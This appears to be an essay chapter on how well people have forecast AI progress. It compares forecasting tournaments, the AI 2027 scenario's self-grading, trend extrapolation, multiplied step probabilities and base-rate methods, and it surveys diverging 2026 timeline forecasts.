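Plenty of people were as surprised as Christiano. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

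| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four errors aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models would have got all of them wrong. The forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general. They were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, when it actually cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change. That assumption did well because most of the questions were about things that change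 slowly or rarely happen.

The tournament also asked about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. People who were more worried did neither better nor worse on the short-term questions. This counts slightly against the charge that worry about AI comes from poor judgement, though it doesn't support the worry either.

Some forecasts of specific results were too optimistic. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. No model did, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came more than eight months after his deadline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters had expected higher benchmark scores in 2025 than the models reached. According to the report, though, the forecasters as a group had little reason to revise their views.

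Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over a longer period of 18 months and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies expected progress to be a little faster than it was, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18. He says he underestimated progress too, although critics had accused him in 2025 of believing company hype.

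Underestimates continued in 2026. In a survey that began on 20 April, experts and superforecasters predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year with an 80 per cent success rate. Their median forecasts were 3.4 and 3.5 hours respectively, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

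### The fire alarm

Yudkowsky had offered an explanation for such underestimates in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that when researchers say general intelligence is decades away, they are often reporting how hard they find it to get anything working with their current tools. The people who eventually build it will have different tools, which may make things easy that are now difficult or impossible.

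He gave examples from other fields. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that nobody could sustain a nuclear chain reaction in uranium, and in 1942 he supervised the first sustained reaction. If an expert would feel that a breakthrough was far off whether it was three or fifty years away, the feeling has a likelihood ratio of 1 and we can learn nothing from it about the timing.

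The title refers to an experiment from 1968 in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported it, but someone reported it in only 38 per cent of the groups of three. Yudkowsky thinks the main use of a fire alarm is to let people leave without looking foolish, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no event to serve this purpose for AI, because people would explain away each new success.

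He also described asking a panel of researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them named a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. Systems were then scoring 50 to 60 per cent. The forecast seems to have narrowly held. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 70 per cent in early 2019, and another model reached 90 per cent by the end of that year.

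The argument works against confident claims that general intelligence is far away, but it gives no reason to think general intelligence is close, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it was. His historical examples are also selective, because he chose technologies that arrived soon after an expert doubted them. People who thought in 1960 that fusion power was decades away were right. Researchers whose tools have just started to work well can also make the opposite mistake and expect the remaining problems to be as easy as the last one.

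### Forecasts of general ability

Early AI researchers inferred too much from narrow successes. In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do", which they still can't do more than sixty years later.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would do better than them within five years. He had good evidence about image analysis, since his own students had built AlexNet and similar networks were learning to find tumours in scans. But hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021, and they still do. Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with the patient's history and discuss it with other doctors.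 Hinton later said that he had meant only image analysis, a much narrower claim than the one people remember.

Forecasts about self-driving cars have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Promises that the cars would arrive by 2020 were premature, and the technology was no longer stuck by the time Larson claimed it was.

Of the five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger has settled, only the olympiad gold, a specific result, came true. The other four were all about jobs or general ability: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce. Five cases are very few, and the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Still, people could easily make two errors at once, expecting a machine to take longer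 to pass a test than it does and overestimating how much of the job the test covers.

Most of these overestimates came from people who were building AI or running companies that did: Simon, Hinton, Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The kind of AI-risk thinkers the critics have in mind made fewer forecasts that can be scored. Yudkowsky's known mistakes about specific results were underestimates. He lost money betting against AlphaGo's progress and gave AI only a 16 per cent chance of olympiad gold. A forecast with dates and numbers is the best test of how well AI-risk thinkers predict general ability.

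### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in *AI 2027* in which AI takes over the work of programmers, then of AI researchers, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. They have since stressed that 2027 was their most likely year. Their median estimates, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of happening, were somewhat later.

Early in 2026 the group behind the scenario compared its numbers for 2025 with what had happened. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. The individual results varied a lot:

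- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the best score was supposed to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The leading American companies were within about two months of one another, where the scenario had put the leader three to nine months ahead.

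The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group averaged within each category first so that these seven would not dominate. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent.

The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was especially low, and readers argued about what it meant. One of the scenario's authors explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that they had mainly lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, so progress was behind schedule even if the rate of improvement was similar. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's.

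These are good results for such a detailed forecast, even allowing for the forecasters having graded themselves. If narrow successes had badly misled them, they should have been wrong by much more. But the predictions whose dates have passed are mostly about test scores, money and computing power. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become about 32, which moves the beginning of the takeoff to the end of 2027. This calculation assumes that the takeoff will happen and estimates only its date, so the accuracy of the early predictions is weak evidence for the later ones.

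### Extending a trend

Forecasters most often get from evidence about particular tasks to a date for general ability by extending a trend. In August the AI Futures Project did this with *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the project assumed that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. It then calculated when uplift would reach the level at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

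Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, and a threshold of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift would reach the threshold in spring 2028. But estimates of the starting point differ. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in April, while a METR study had measured between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considers that range too low because people who benefit most from AI were less willing to take part. If uplift starts at 1.04 and the other estimates stay the same, the date moves to 2030. If it starts at 4 and the excess doubles every three and a half months, the date moves to mid-2027.

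Extending a trend also assumes that whatever the graph measures will stay connected to general ability. It may not, because progress is fastest where answers are easy to check. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, admits to underestimating this effect. The forecaster had expected time horizons to be about four times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's usual ones, but the ratio now seems to be about 20. Someone who extended the trend on the easily checked tasks alone would predict human-level programming much too early.

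### Multiplying the steps

Another method is to list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used it to argue that transformative AGI by 2043 was less than 1 per cent likely. They defined transformative AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than human cost. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The right-hand column below shows how the result changes if a more optimistic reader raises five of the estimates. The higher values are invented but not extreme.

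| Step | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | More optimistic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 80% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 70% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 50% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 80% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 70% |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 38% | 38% |
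| All of these | 0.4% | 6% |

Each of the five changes is at most about threefold, but together they raise the answer fifteenfold. So the method is very sensitive to consistent bias in one direction, which is hard to notice because each number looks reasonable.

When estimating the probability of a later step, it is also hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have succeeded. If researchers had invented algorithms that could do any job and learn faster than a person, investors would probably pay for a great many chips, so the later probabilities should be much higher than they seem today. A forecast by the election forecaster Nate Silver in August 2015 shows how this can go wrong. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and suggested a 50 per cent chance for each, which comes to about 2 per cent overall. Trump won the nomination.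 The chances for the later stages should have been higher, because a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start.

However, the method has the advantage of making forecasters consider requirements that a graph of test scores leaves out, such as robots and electricity. Hinton might have given a better forecast if he had listed what a hospital needs before it can do without radiologists.

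### Counting past failures

A third method is to set aside the details of a prediction and check how often similar predictions have come true. People have been predicting human-level AI within a generation since the 1950s, and they have always been wrong, so the next prediction is probably wrong too.

Laplace's rule of succession is an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is m ÷ (n + m + 1). The result depends on the starting year, which the formula does not specify. If researchers have been trying since 1956, they have failed for 70 years, and the chance of success within ten more is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12 per cent. If the serious attempt began with AlexNet in 2012, they have failed for only 14 years, and the chance is 10 ÷ 25, or 40 per cent.

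A record of failure also looks the same just before a success as it does decades earlier. In 2021, someone counting failed attempts at machine conversation would have found about sixty years of them. The number of failed announcements also depends partly on how many people like making announcements. This method works best as a starting point, to be adjusted as evidence comes in. In the tournament, for example, assuming no change did well across the 38 questions but would have missed every one of the big AI results.

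### The same evidence, different dates

In November 2026 these methods produced very different answers. On 5 November METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company to reach this conclusion. It rests on scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, calling it proprietary.

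The report was decisive for some forecasters. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, which was less than three months old, the chance of an acceleration this large had been under 4 per cent.

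When an event that unlikely seems to have happened, the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed the model. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much came from AI.

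The forecast dates also move a lot. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer had just moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It is good to revise a forecast in response to evidence, but if a few months of evidence can move a date by more than a year, the exact date doesn't deserve much trust.

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are far more cautious. They give an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. The panel's demanding definition requires a commercially available system to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This explains part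 of the difference, but Lifland and colleagues also mean all white-collar work. If AGI comes this century, the panel's experts give a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039, which makes their overall chance by then about 20 per cent. Lifland and colleagues give at least 35 per cent by the end of 2027. The panel answered in April and May, before the mathematical proofs and METR's report, and some members may have changed their minds since.

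Naam, a technologist, accepts the benchmark scores but denies that they measure real work. He relies on figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At Google, AI completed tasks about nine minutes long 80 per cent of the time. At OpenAI, the equivalent length was 16 minutes after he adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates of these lengths based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

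If real tasks were getting longer as fast as benchmark tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of less than two years. Naam's more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly than benchmark tasks between June and October, though this covers only four months at one company. The size of the gap is also disputed. Redwood Research had estimated only a two- or threefold difference between METR's tasks and typical work inside AI companies. Naam's figure may be larger partly because METR times skilled programmers who aren't specialists in the particular field, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster.

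Marcus hasn't accepted that OpenAI's mathematical results are a step towards general intelligence, so he has no reason to bring any date forward because of them. At the end of 2024 he bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI would not manage eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. *2025 in AI predictions* records his further forecast that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025. The tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and turning written proofs into a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra did something close to the second task with the Navier–Stokes proof.

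These people would still disagree even if they agreed more about the next benchmark score. Epoch AI noticed this with Lifland and the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. Both can expect similar scores, but Mechanize's founders think the scores are weaker evidence of how close AI is to matching people, so they expect AI to take much longer to get there.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

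Several of these forecasts have deadlines in 2027. Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI" by early that year. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to state this forecast precisely enough to check, and argues that it is unlikely to come true. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman researcher, the *AI 2027* scenario and Marcus's bet with Brundage can all be checked by the end of that year.

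Christiano has become much more alarmed since the olympiad bet. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi (2026) reports that Patel summarised Christiano's view as a 1 in 3 chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. A year without one would be only weak evidence against this view, because Christiano already considers that the more likely outcome. If his estimate is 1 in 3 and Naam's would have been 1 in 100, the likelihood ratio would be 0.99 ÷ 0.67, or about 1.5, in Naam's favour.

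One tournament question was whether Bostrom will have said by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast can't be judged until 2043, and the panel's median date is later than that.

Many of the forecasts with the shortest timelines are also conditional. The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, but it also wants companies and governments to slow development down. If they do, the dates will pass without a superhuman researcher, and nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.
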